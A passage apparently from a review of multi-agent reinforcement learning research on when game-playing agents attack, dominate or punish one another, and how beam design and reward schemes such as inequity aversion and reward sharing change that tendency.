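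Nature World News (2017) reported that the agents with larger networks fired more even when there was plenty of fruit. This roughly matches DeepMind's statement that larger networks tagged more at every level of scarcity. The difficulty of aiming does not explain this well, because if removing a rival gains nothing, an agent that aims well has no more reason to fire than one that aims badly. But fruit may still have been somewhat scarce in the most plentiful setting, in which case the difficulty of aiming would explain the result.

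Larger networks may also pick apples faster, which could give agents more reason to attack. In the earlier calculation, the map supplied one apple per step, each agent could harvest 0.5, and an attack lost the attacker five apples. If each agent can harvest 0.8 instead, two agents sharing the map still get 0.5 each, but one alone gets 0.8. With the same aiming and removal times, the attacker gains 25 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.5 = 2.5 apples, before discounting. Apples are now scarce because the two agents can harvest more than the map supplies. Leibo and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. It resembles the Commons Game, where the agents' growing skill at harvesting created the scarcity that later made tagging worthwhile.

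An agent can be more capable in several ways, and they affect aggression differently. An agent with better aim spends less time on an attack and gains more from it, while an agent that is better at dodging makes attacks on itself less profitable. Faster harvesting makes the same supply of apples scarcer for everyone. Better coordination lets agents hunt together in Wolfpack, and in another game it might let them attack a rival together.

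Network size could affect all of these skills, but it does not change the discount factor, which is a fixed setting, or give an agent a memory. Its effect on beam use in Gathering is the net result of whatever skills improved, and it comes from one game and one learning method. Each agent also faced an opponent that was still learning, and the paper describes no matches between agents with large and small networks. If the agent with the large network fired more in such a match than against an equal, because the weaker opponent was easier to hit, that would show how much the target's skill matters.

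### Other algorithms and larger networks

The 2017 finding has been widely retold, but no published study appears to have repeated the comparison of network sizes in Gathering or Wolfpack, whether with another algorithm or with the much larger networks that are now common.

The nine games of Guo and colleagues would suit a follow-up. One of them, Coop Mining, resembles Wolfpack. An agent can mine iron alone for one point, while gold earns each miner more points but requires agents to work together. Guo and colleagues compared learning algorithms and rewards in this game, not network sizes. Agents mined about 522 units of gold when each learned independently from a shared reward, and 571 with a method that uses information from all agents during training. They mined only 285 with a third method, which scores the group's joint action by adding up separate value estimates. Guo and colleagues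 say that this simple addition limits how well the method can represent complicated interactions between agents. Evidently, an algorithm can limit coordination in ways that the number of units in a network does not measure.

Exploration can matter as much. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that all use one deep Q-network and play social dilemmas with their four neighbours on a grid. Changing the exploration settings alone could make cooperation collapse. Agents in Gathering use separate networks, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, it is a reason to be careful about attributing a change in behaviour to intelligence when all the agents were trained with the same recipe.

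A larger network does not always learn better. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that enlarging a network that learns from images often makes its performance worse. Most of the damage came from the layer that first combines the image features, since enlarging that layer alone reduced performance about as much as enlarging the whole network. But *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports large gains from deeper networks with a different training method. In one task, where a simulated humanoid moves through a maze, performance kept improving at depths of 256 and 1,024 layers. Anyone repeating the Gathering experiment with large networks would therefore need to check that the larger networks play better before treating size as a measure of capability.

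An added ability can also lead agents to fire less. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* gave agents in a version of Gathering a way to estimate how cooperative their opponent is, mainly from how often it fires. Two such agents ended in full cooperation from every combination of starting policies, even when both began by defecting. They took longer to cooperate than in the study's other game because each had to watch the other collect fruit for some time without firing. The method was designed to produce cooperation, so the result is weak evidence of what capable agents do by default. It does show that more information about a rival can make an agent more peaceful, contrary to a simple link between intelligence and aggression.

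*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) measures overload, which happens when too many agents demand the same limited resource, such as charging slots, at once. When resources were scarce, reinforcement learning and a mixture of different models made overload more likely, while the formation of groups that the paper calls tribes reduced the risk. Overload doesn't involve an attack, so these results don't show that more capable learners attack more, although the title may seem to support that popular reading.

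In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, some of the most successful players of Gathering never attacked. Language models wrote programs for ten agents and revised them after seeing the results. With the best programs, the ten agents together collected about 4.6 apples per step, close to the map's maximum of about 4.8. A simple Q-learner collected 0.77, and a program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29. Some of the best programs divided the map into territories, so that each agent picked the apples nearest to it. Peaceful behaviour alone was not enough for a good harvest, and planning where each agent went made a large difference. But all ten agents ran the same program, and the language model's task was to raise their average reward. An attack that only moved apples from one agent to another could not raise that average, so the experiment did not reward selfish attacks.

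## Attacks aimed at particular opponents: rank and punishment

An agent that attacks in 60 per cent of its encounters may attack every rival with that probability, or it may always attack three of its five rivals and never the other two. Agents with these two patterns have the same attack rate, even if the rate counts only encounters in which an attack was possible. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record whom each agent attacks and, ideally, what the target did beforehand.

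### A pecking order among six agents

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a game called Chicken Coop, in which an agent sees nothing except the identity of its opponent. In each episode, six agents meet in random pairs and play one round of Chicken. Each chooses hawk, which means attacking, or dove, which means yielding. The scores are as follows, with the row player's first:

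| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

The researchers trained 300 populations of six agents. Each agent had its own neural network, learned with PPO from its own score, and played only against members of its own population. The researchers define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of its games in which it plays hawk. One agent dominates another if, in the games between them, its hawk share is more than 55 percentage points higher. Shares of 90 and 10 per cent would count as dominance, while 70 and 30 per cent would not.

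In the populations that Rachum and colleagues plot, the agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels. An agent's level depends on how many others it dominates, because it mostly plays hawk against those and dove against the rest. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

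Chance seems to have determined which agent ranked highest. Six agents can form 720 different linear hierarchies. Assuming each cyclic hierarchy appeared only once, 283 populations formed linear ones. If their rankings had been random, we would expect about 234 different linear hierarchies, close to the 231 the study found.

Cycles are much rarer than chance would produce, though. If independent coin tosses had decided which agent played hawk in each of the 15 pairs, about 98 per cent of populations would contain a cycle. A likely reason is that each agent uses one network for all five opponents, so learning to play hawk against one makes it somewhat more hawkish towards the others. Giving each agent a separate network for each opponent would test this explanation. If it is right, cycles should become common.

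### More hawk play with less damage

The payoffs show why it matters that agents can recognise one another. The following calculation uses the numbers from Chicken Coop but does not come from the paper. Suppose first that agents cannot tell their opponents apart and all behave alike, playing hawk with probability p. Nobody gains by changing if hawk and dove bring the same average score:

5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = −2 × p

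This gives p = 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Two hawks meet in about 15 per cent of games, and each agent averages −10/13 points per game, or about −0.77.

In a settled hierarchy, one agent in each pair plays hawk and the other plays dove. Hawk play rises to 50 per cent, but two hawks never meet, and the average score is (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5. Measuring only how often agents attack would make the population with the hierarchy seem more violent, although its members score much higher on average.

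They do not all benefit equally. In a straight line of six, the scores are:

| Opponents dominated | Share of hawk play | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0% | −2.0 |

Only the agent at the bottom does worse than it would without recognition. It cannot improve its score by fighting back, because it would lose 10 points instead of 2 by playing hawk against an opponent that always plays hawk.

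Agents that can't recognise one another could also divide into two that always play hawk and four that always play dove. Again, no agent would gain by switching alone, but the two hawks would still clash whenever they met, and the average score would be only about 0.13.

With these payoffs, a hierarchy does better than peace because two doves get nothing, so a pair collects more in total when one attacks and the other yields. For the same reason, the game fails one condition for a social dilemma, which is that mutual cooperation must score higher than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. If two doves earned 2 points each, a hierarchy would still beat play without recognition of opponents, at 1.5 points against about 0.91, but a population of doves would do better than either.

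Recognition also lets a small difference between two agents grow. Suppose A plays hawk in half of its games with B. B then averages −2.5 points from hawk and −1 from dove, so it learns to yield more often. Once B plays hawk in only 30 per cent of these games, A averages 0.5 from hawk and −0.6 from dove, so it learns to attack more. If A could not tell B from the others, B's yielding would barely affect A's estimate of the value of attacking.

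Rachum and colleagues tested this link by replacing the opponent's identity with a random number in a share of the games, ranging from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. They trained ten populations at each step. As agents became less able to identify their opponents reliably, the members of a pair differed less in how often they played hawk, and the tendency to form a hierarchy weakened. This is good causal evidence because the payoffs and the learning method stayed the same throughout.

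### Passing the order on

The hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. The researchers placed agents from a trained population among untrained ones, which then learned while the experienced agents played as before. They measured how many of the relationships between pairs of newcomers matched those in the old population. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80 per cent, or about five of the six pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

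The experienced agents don't play in games between two newcomers, so they cannot directly teach newcomers how to treat each other. But they treat each newcomer differently depending on which agent it replaced. A newcomer learns to attack if both experienced agents play dove against it, and to yield if both play hawk. It probably carries these habits into games with other newcomers.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose two newcomers reproduce the old order whenever an experienced agent ranks between them, because that agent attacks one and yields to the other. If no experienced agent ranks between them, both newcomers are treated the same way and match the old order half the time by chance. With two experienced agents picked at random, half of the newcomer pairs have an experienced agent between them, so the average match is 75 per cent. That is close to the reported median, and it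 doesn't require any newcomer to learn the whole hierarchy.

Rachum and colleagues compare their agents with hens and mice. The comparison with mice is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because they chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to mice. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. Averaging over such a run could make two agents look equal when each had dominated the other for half the run.

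A hierarchy can form without attacks. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) looks for hierarchies among agents that learn to push a box together. These agents share a goal, so if some lead and others follow, that would not be evidence of aggression.

### Punishing those who break a rule

Rachum and colleagues describe hawk play against subordinates as a sanction because it penalizes any attempt to rebel. But the dominant agent chooses hawk without knowing what the other will do, so it attacks whether or not the other yields. Punishment in a stricter sense depends on what the target has done, while predation depends on what the attacker can get from the target, such as its food or the apples it would have picked. An agent that keeps intruders out of its territory falls in between, because it responds to what they do but also keeps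 the apples there for itself.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) removed most of the predatory motive. Populations of twelve agents learned to collect berries, and eight of the twelve played in each 1,000-step episode. Each berry gave 4 points, and there were enough for everyone. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent started getting only 1 point per berry. This delay makes it hard for an agent to learn which berry caused the drop.

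Agents could also zap one another. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see its own mark. The scores for a hit depended on the mark:

| | Shooter | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target carries a mark** | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| **Target carries no mark** | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Because berries are plentiful and hitting an innocent agent carries a penalty, no agent gains by driving off a competitor. Hits on marked agents therefore count as punishment, and hits on unmarked agents as mistakes. This distinction is clear because the designers built it into the rewards. But they also gave 15 points for each correct hit, nearly as much as four berries. The experiment can therefore show how agents learn to enforce a rule when enforcement is rewarded, but not that they would do so for the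 sake of the group. In fact, a punisher loses the points it earned from correct hits once everyone obeys.

Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and populations with a second taboo on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a "silly rule". They trained 15 populations with each of the two sets of taboos. Agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo. After the early stages of training, groups with the taboo also earned more total reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

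The agents first learned not to hit unmarked agents. They then became better at hitting marked ones, so these hits increased. Finally, they learned to avoid the taboo berries, and hits declined because fewer agents carried marks. This decline does not show that the agents had become less ready to punish.

To measure how readily agents zap a marked player, apart from how often they get the chance, the researchers took agents out of the group at different points in training and put each in an empty room with one marked player for up to 30 steps. The agents did not learn during this test. Those from populations with the extra, pointless taboo zapped the marked player sooner, and in a similar test with a single berry, they avoided poisonous berries more.

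Populations with the silly rule also earned more in total during the middle of training. The difference was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten periods, but the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice, since chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, and two taboos give agents more chances to learn it. Better enforcement then makes the link between the poisonous berry and the punishment easier to learn.

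The correlations fit this account. With only the important rule, populations that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). But with both rules, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39), and with 15 populations it could easily be due to chance.

### What a misdirected hit costs

In this game, when one agent hits an innocent agent, the two together lose 55 points instead of 20. Hitting innocent agents also weakens the incentive for others to avoid the taboo berry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets hit with probability 0.6 after eating a taboo berry and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Eating the berry then adds 35 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 17.5 points of expected punishment, far more than the 4 points it brings. If the probability of hitting an innocent agent rises to 0.5, eating the berry adds only 3.5 points of expected punishment. That is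 less than the 4 points gained, so a shortsighted agent does better by breaking the rule, even though hits are more frequent.

The penalty for mistakes limits such indiscriminate punishment. An agent gains from zapping only if 15 × q − 20 × (1 − q) is positive, where q is the share of its hits that land on marked agents, so q must be more than four in seven. Köster and colleagues point out that these mistakes arise from the difficulty of learning, whereas in many simpler models researchers have to add them as random noise.

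Even a correct hit lowers the group's total score by 20 points, so punishment benefits the group only by preventing offences. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each later berry. Preventing a poisoning therefore makes up for one correct hit if it would have affected at least seven berries, and for one mistaken hit if it would have affected at least 19.

### Learning whom the group punishes

The game marked offenders, so the agents of Köster and colleagues did not have to work out what was forbidden. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed this help in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents learn from a public record of who zapped whom and in what situation. The record also includes every time an agent had another in range and its beam ready but did not fire. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.

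Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a second network that predicts from a picture of a situation whether the group would zap. The agent gets a small extra reward for a zap that the classifier predicts and loses twice that amount for a zap that it doesn't predict. The researchers therefore reward agents for punishing as the group does, but don't specify which rule to enforce.

They tested this in two games. In the first, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by agreeing on one. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green. All of the agents would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, so a grey agent is probably eating berries that others planted. In the second game, agents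 have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples can grow.

The classifier helped in both games. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the berry patches on average, and agents with the classifier earned more than those without it. Results were similar over ten runs of the cleaning game. Yet the total number of zaps did not visibly change in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game. The improvement therefore came from whom the agents zapped, which a total count would not show.

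A zap in these games is harder to interpret than one in the experiment with marked offenders. The first hit freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. In either case, the shooter may gain a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues count every zap as disapproval, even when the shooter benefits. They suggest that the classifier may first learn a pattern as simple as zapping a competitor for a visible berry. A norm could therefore begin as predation that the whole group comes to expect.

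The evidence for punishment comes from comparing how likely agents of different colours are to be hit. If a quarter of the agents are grey and receive half of all hits, a grey agent is three times as likely as any other to be a target. With the classifier, agents that switched from the group's main colour to grey or to the second most common colour had a greater risk of being zapped. The comparison with grey agents is ambiguous because they have just eaten and may be standing near berries that others want. The comparison between the two planting colours is better evidence, since both kinds of agent have been planting.

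The size of the extra reward also affects how much predation remains. In the cleaning game, a zap against the norm carries a penalty of 2 points and an apple is worth 1, so an agent that zaps a rival this way gains only if it gets more than two apples as a result. When the researchers lowered the penalty to 0.9, a single apple was enough, and the group's total reward fell slightly. In the berry game, the penalty was only 0.4, less than the value of any berry. An agent could therefore still gain by zapping a competitor when the group disapproved, which may be one reason why the number of zaps did not fall.

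### When the group learns the wrong lesson

Agents can also enforce a norm that suits nobody. In some runs the group settled on blue berries, although every agent prefers either red or green. If agents happen to plant blue early on and zap those who do not plant, the classifiers learn this pattern and the extra reward strengthens it. Each zap then follows the norm, but the group is worse off than it would be with another colour.

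Punishment can also shift towards agents that cooperate. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stop training the classifier after a fixed number of steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's total reward rose sharply and then fell quickly. They could not establish why, but they suggest that the classifier may forget how to treat free riders once there are hardly any left, or that it may learn from stray zaps that hit cooperative agents.

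The way the classifier learns makes the second explanation plausible. Its training gives equal total weight to zaps and to cases in which agents hold their fire, however rare zaps are. In an invented example, free riders are the target in 60 per cent of zaps but in only 20 per cent of the cases in which agents hold their fire. A well-trained classifier then gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 for a free rider, which is above the 0.5 at which a zap earns the extra reward. For a cooperative agent it gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.33. Once all the free riders have reformed, cooperative agents are the only possible targets, and the value for them rises to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Successful punishment could therefore undermine itself, because random variation would then be enough for zapping a cooperator to earn the extra reward.

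When each agent learned only from the zaps it had observed itself, the group did better than without a classifier but worse than with the full public record.

Agents can follow a norm without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer the rules from how experienced agents behave, and the rules can persist as group members come and go. Because the agents comply with the norms they infer, the study leaves open why a selfish agent would obey them. One could test whether punishment sustains a norm in a game with a beam by disabling the beam after the norm has formed and measuring how long the agents follow the norm as they continue learning.

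## Design choices that change the learned tendency

A designer who wants agents to attack less can change the attack beam, the reward, or the way the agents learn. Changing the beam may reduce attacks only by removing opportunities, without changing the agents' tendency to take those that remain. Changing the reward affects what agents gain from attacks they can still make.

### Changing the weapon

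In the earlier scarce-apples example, with a supply of 0.2 apples per step, ten steps of aiming and a 25-step removal gained the attacker 1.5 apples. Suppose the designer also charges the attacker a fee of k apples for each tag. With T for the removal time and c for the aiming time, the gain becomes

0.1 × (T − c) − k

Each change to the beam affects one of these terms:

| Change to the beam | Gain from one attack | An attack stops paying when |
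|---|---|---|
| Fee per tag | 1.5 − k | the fee reaches 1.5 apples |
| Shorter removal | 0.1 × (T − 10) | removal lasts only 10 steps |
| Shorter range | 0.1 × (25 − c) | approaching and aiming take 25 steps |

Discounting makes attacks less attractive, so smaller changes would be enough. A shorter beam range also leaves fewer steps on which a shot can hit, which can by itself lower the raw rate of beam use.

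Penalizing shots rather than hits may stop only the agents with poor aim. Suppose a tag takes two hits and is worth 1.5 apples, and each shot deducts 0.4 apples. An agent that never misses needs two shots, which deduct 0.8 apples and leave it with a gain of 0.7. An agent that misses half the time needs four shots, which deduct 1.6 apples and leave it with a loss of 0.1.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target when it hits, and none when it misses. The beam does not remove the target from the game, so a selfish agent cannot collect extra apples while its rival is gone. Firing could benefit the agent only indirectly, for instance if the target learned to stay away.

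In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents a beam with the same penalties. The selfish agents fired so often early in training that their scores were negative, but they quickly learned to stop. Each hit takes a combined 51 points from the shooter and the target, so about a dozen hits per episode would remove as many points as selfish groups eventually earned in an apple-harvesting game (588).

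This is direct evidence that selfish agents can stop using a weapon they still have. It doesn't show how much the fee contributed, because the beam also lacked the removal effect that makes tagging profitable in Gathering. Both studies kept the fee at 1 point. Training agents with several fees, including zero, and with and without removal would separate the fee's effect from that of removal.

These agents gave up the beam but still couldn't reliably avoid running out of apples. A penalty for using the beam discourages an agent from driving off a rival to take its apples, but it equally discourages punishing a rival that picks too much. If punishing a rival brings no reward, a selfish agent has no reason to accept the penalty.

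### Harm without a beam

Removing the beam reduces the beam-use rate to zero, no matter what the agents would have done with it. The agents still compete for the same apples and can harm one another in other ways.

If agents cannot walk through one another, an agent could block a rival's path by standing in the only entrance to a room. But it can't pick apples elsewhere while it stands there, so blocking often reduces its own harvest. An agent with a beam can harvest inside the room and fire only when another agent approaches.

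An agent gives up less by exhausting the supply, because it collects apples as it does so. Suppose a patch is down to its last apple, and leaving it would eventually bring the agent five apples if no rival took it first. If a rival takes it with probability q, leaving it yields 5 × (1 − q) apples on average, while picking it yields one. Leaving it is better only if q is below 0.8. A beam can lower q by keeping rivals away, but without one, an agent in a crowd may do best to take the last apple.

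In the Commons Game, agents without the beam often used up the apples. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* found that group size mattered in a later version of the game. Groups of two to four selfish agents maintained good harvests in all five training runs, but performance collapsed in groups of five to seven. The study measured total reward, not how often agents attacked, so the result concerns only overpicking.

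### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues left the beam in place and changed what agents learn to maximise. They adapted a model from behavioural economics called inequity aversion, in which an agent loses reward when its income differs from that of others. For agent i in a group of N, the reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all other agents j. Here α is the weight on being behind, which the researchers loosely call envy, and β is the weight on being ahead, which they call guilt. Like greed and fear, these are names for terms in a formula.

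Agents rarely pick apples on exactly the same step, so comparing single rewards would make little sense. The researchers therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

eⱼ ← γλ × eⱼ + rⱼ

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can see everyone's running total.

Guilt can remove the advantage of attacking. In the earlier table for a full episode of Gathering, two peaceful agents collected 100 apples each, while a lone attacker collected 143 and its peaceful rival 29. If guilt applies to these episode totals with a weight of 0.5, the attacker's score falls by half of its 114-apple lead, to 86. It would then do better to remain peaceful, as it would at any weight above about 0.38. These weights are not comparable with those of Hughes and colleagues, who apply the penalty at every step.

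However, guilt does not help a peaceful agent whose rival attacks. That agent still gets 29 apples if it stays peaceful and 71 if it shoots back, which leaves neither agent ahead. The incentive to attack a peaceful rival (greed) is gone, but the incentive to attack an aggressive one (fear) remains, so the game has changed from a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

Envy, a penalty for being behind other agents, can give an agent a new reason to attack. Suppose one agent in a group of five has a running total of 3, one rival has 5 and the other three have 2 each. With the envy weight α at 5, the value that worked best, the agent loses 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 points per step for being behind. The agent loses 1 point by fining the leader, and the fine puts the leader far behind everyone. The agent's total falls to 2, but nobody is ahead of it, so the penalty disappears.

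Hughes and colleagues tested this possibility in a small game called Take apples. Two players are in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The player with fewer apples can press a button that removes all the apples the other has not yet collected. Selfish agents did not press the button, as the theory predicts, because doing so gained them nothing. Envious agents pressed it to reduce the other's reward, although they got no apples by doing so. Both types had the same button and pressing it takes no aim, so the difference is good evidence that the reward created a learned tendency.

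In the larger experiments, groups of five agents learned with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The baseline used the same method without the extra terms. In Harvest, where apples regrow faster near other apples, a single envious agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably. It fined agents that picked too much as soon as they got ahead. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared.

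This improvement in the harvest came with heavy losses from fines for attacks, so the higher total does not show that the agents were peaceful. The published curves show rewards, apples and sustainability, not shots, but readers can calculate the number of hits from them. Apples are the only source of positive reward and each hit costs the group 51 points, so the number of hits equals the apples eaten minus the total reward, divided by 51. For example, a group that ate 1,000 apples and scored 490 must have made ten hits.

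Guilt worked better in Cleanup, where apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river, and the group did well without large losses to fines. This worked only when most of the group had the guilt term. Guilty agents lose reward for being ahead, which gives them no protection against agents without that term. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", which fits the Stag Hunt above.

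### A preferred division of reward

McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, a concept from psychology for how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. They describe the division of reward as an angle:

θ = arctan( average reward of the others / own reward )

At 0 degrees the agent gets everything, at 45 degrees it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90 degrees it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward for deviating from it:

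Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × | target angle − θ |

The weight w sets how much the deviation matters. Applied to the Gathering table, the formula gives these angles:

| Outcome for the agent | Own apples | Rival's apples | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both peaceful | 100 | 100 | 45° |
| Agent attacks a peaceful rival | 143 | 29 | 11° |
| Agent is the peaceful victim | 29 | 143 | 79° |
| Both attack | 71 | 71 | 45° |

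An agent with a target angle of 45 degrees loses reward if it exploits a peaceful rival. But two agents that constantly shoot at each other also divide their apples equally, so the angle term does not favour peace over mutual attack. An agent with a target of 90 degrees gets closest to that angle when its rival takes most of the apples, which makes it easy to exploit.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five for each episode. They compared mixed populations, whose members had different targets, with baseline populations, whose members all had the same target. They did this in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches. An equality score of 1 again means equal earnings.

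| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic populations earned the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of it while the others held back. Mixed populations divided the reward more evenly. Across all mixed populations, the median agent earned 27.8, compared with 15.8 in populations with a single target.

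The study does not report beam use by target angle, so it is unclear whether altruistic agents fire less. In one mixed population, agents with higher target angles kept more distance from others. Greater distance reduces the opportunities to hit anyone, so a lower firing rate alone would not show that these agents were less inclined to fire when they had the chance.

Guo and colleagues tried five target angles in each of their nine games. In the open harvest game, the total was 80 at 0 degrees, 68 at 45 degrees and 255 at 90 degrees. Aiming for an equal division (45 degrees) did not help, perhaps because agents that strip the map together also end up with equal shares. At 90 degrees, agents left about 38 apples on the map. Agents trained on a common reward left 24 but collected far more. Because altruistic agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, as Guo and colleagues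 warn, a full map can be a sign of inactivity.

### Sharing the rival's apples

Another approach gives each agent a stake in what the others earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let every agent keep a fraction s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. In a group of n, agent i then receives

rᵢ′ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ

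The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which cooperating is best for every agent, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, it is 0.75. An agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4 × s by defecting, because the other agent earns nothing to share. Against a defector, it gets 4 × (1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when s is below 0.75. The self-interest level is two thirds for the versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt that Willis and colleagues use.

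The same method shows when the scarce-apples attack stops paying. Let q = 1 − s be the share of its apples that each of two agents passes to the other. An attack gains the attacker 1.5 apples and costs the victim 0.1 apples on each of 25 steps, or 2.5 in total. The attacker keeps only part of its gain and now bears part of the victim's loss:

(1 − q) × 1.5 − q × 2.5 = 1.5 − 4q

The gain from attacking reaches zero at q = 0.375, where q is the share of its rival's apples that each agent receives. Above that share, attacking no longer benefits the attacker, although using the beam still carries no penalty and the beam works as before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.34.

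A share of three eighths is also enough, over a whole episode, to stop an agent from gaining by shooting back at an attacker. With a share of 40 per cent, an agent facing an attacker gets about 74 apples per episode if it stays peaceful and 71 if it attacks too. Sharing therefore removes fear as well as greed, whereas guilt removed only greed, because the victim gets part of what the attacker collects, provided that the attacker really hands over its share.

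As long as one agent could harvest the whole supply, the threshold does not depend on how scarce the apples are:

q = (T − c) / (2T − c)

Scarcity changes the attacker's gain and the victim's loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the share needed to prevent attacks. A more skilled agent, which needs only five steps to aim, requires a share of 44 per cent instead of 37.5 per cent. A share that prevents attacks by agents that aim poorly might therefore fail once their aim improves.

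In this example, the agents give up the apples they share. A designer could instead leave each agent's own reward intact and add a bonus for the rival's apples. The attacker would then keep its full gain of 1.5, and the bonus would have to be 60 per cent of the rival's harvest to cancel that gain.

Sharing reward selectively can help in larger groups. Willis and colleagues compare two Prisoner's Dilemmas with three players. If each cooperator's help is divided between both of the others, players can keep at most three fifths of their reward. If each player helps only one other, they can keep three quarters, provided they pass the remaining quarter to the player whose choice affects them. In a game with a beam, this suggests sharing reward with neighbours close enough to shoot the agent.

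*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* extends the measure to games in which agents must learn what to do. The researchers first trained selfish agents, then gradually increased the share of reward each gave away until the total reward stopped improving significantly. In Commons Harvest, seven agents scored an average of 295 when each kept a third of its reward and 540 when each kept 29 per cent, so the estimated self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33. For Cleanup, a public-goods game, it was between 0.25 and 0.29.

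These levels partly reflect the agents' history. Agents that had first learned to harvest alone could also learn to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, although they took longer. The published values are conservative because starting from selfish habits is a harder test.

The experiments measured only total reward, so they do not show whether attacks declined. The theory doesn't guarantee a decline either. In Gathering, a tag mainly moves apples from one agent to the other and wastes time, so agents that share all rewards equally have no reason to tag. In the Commons Game, however, some tagging increased the group's harvest by reducing the number of harvesters, so agents working for a common reward could have reason to keep tagging.

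### Common reward and theft in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues compared individual reward, common reward and three levels of sharing between them in all nine games. The sharing ratio is the value to an agent of one point earned by another agent, relative to a point it earns itself. Individual reward has a ratio of 0 and common reward a ratio of 1. The agents learned with PPO, and the figures are average total rewards:

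| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In Clean Up, agents did worse with a common reward than when they shared only part of their rewards. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell which of its actions helped, and it is also rewarded when others do the work. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward reduces both problems.

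The harvest results do not include the number of zaps. Coins, a two-player game, comes much closer to measuring harm. Each coin has the colour of one player, but either player can pick it up for 1 point. If a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Taking the other player's coin requires no weapon and no more skill than ordinary collecting.

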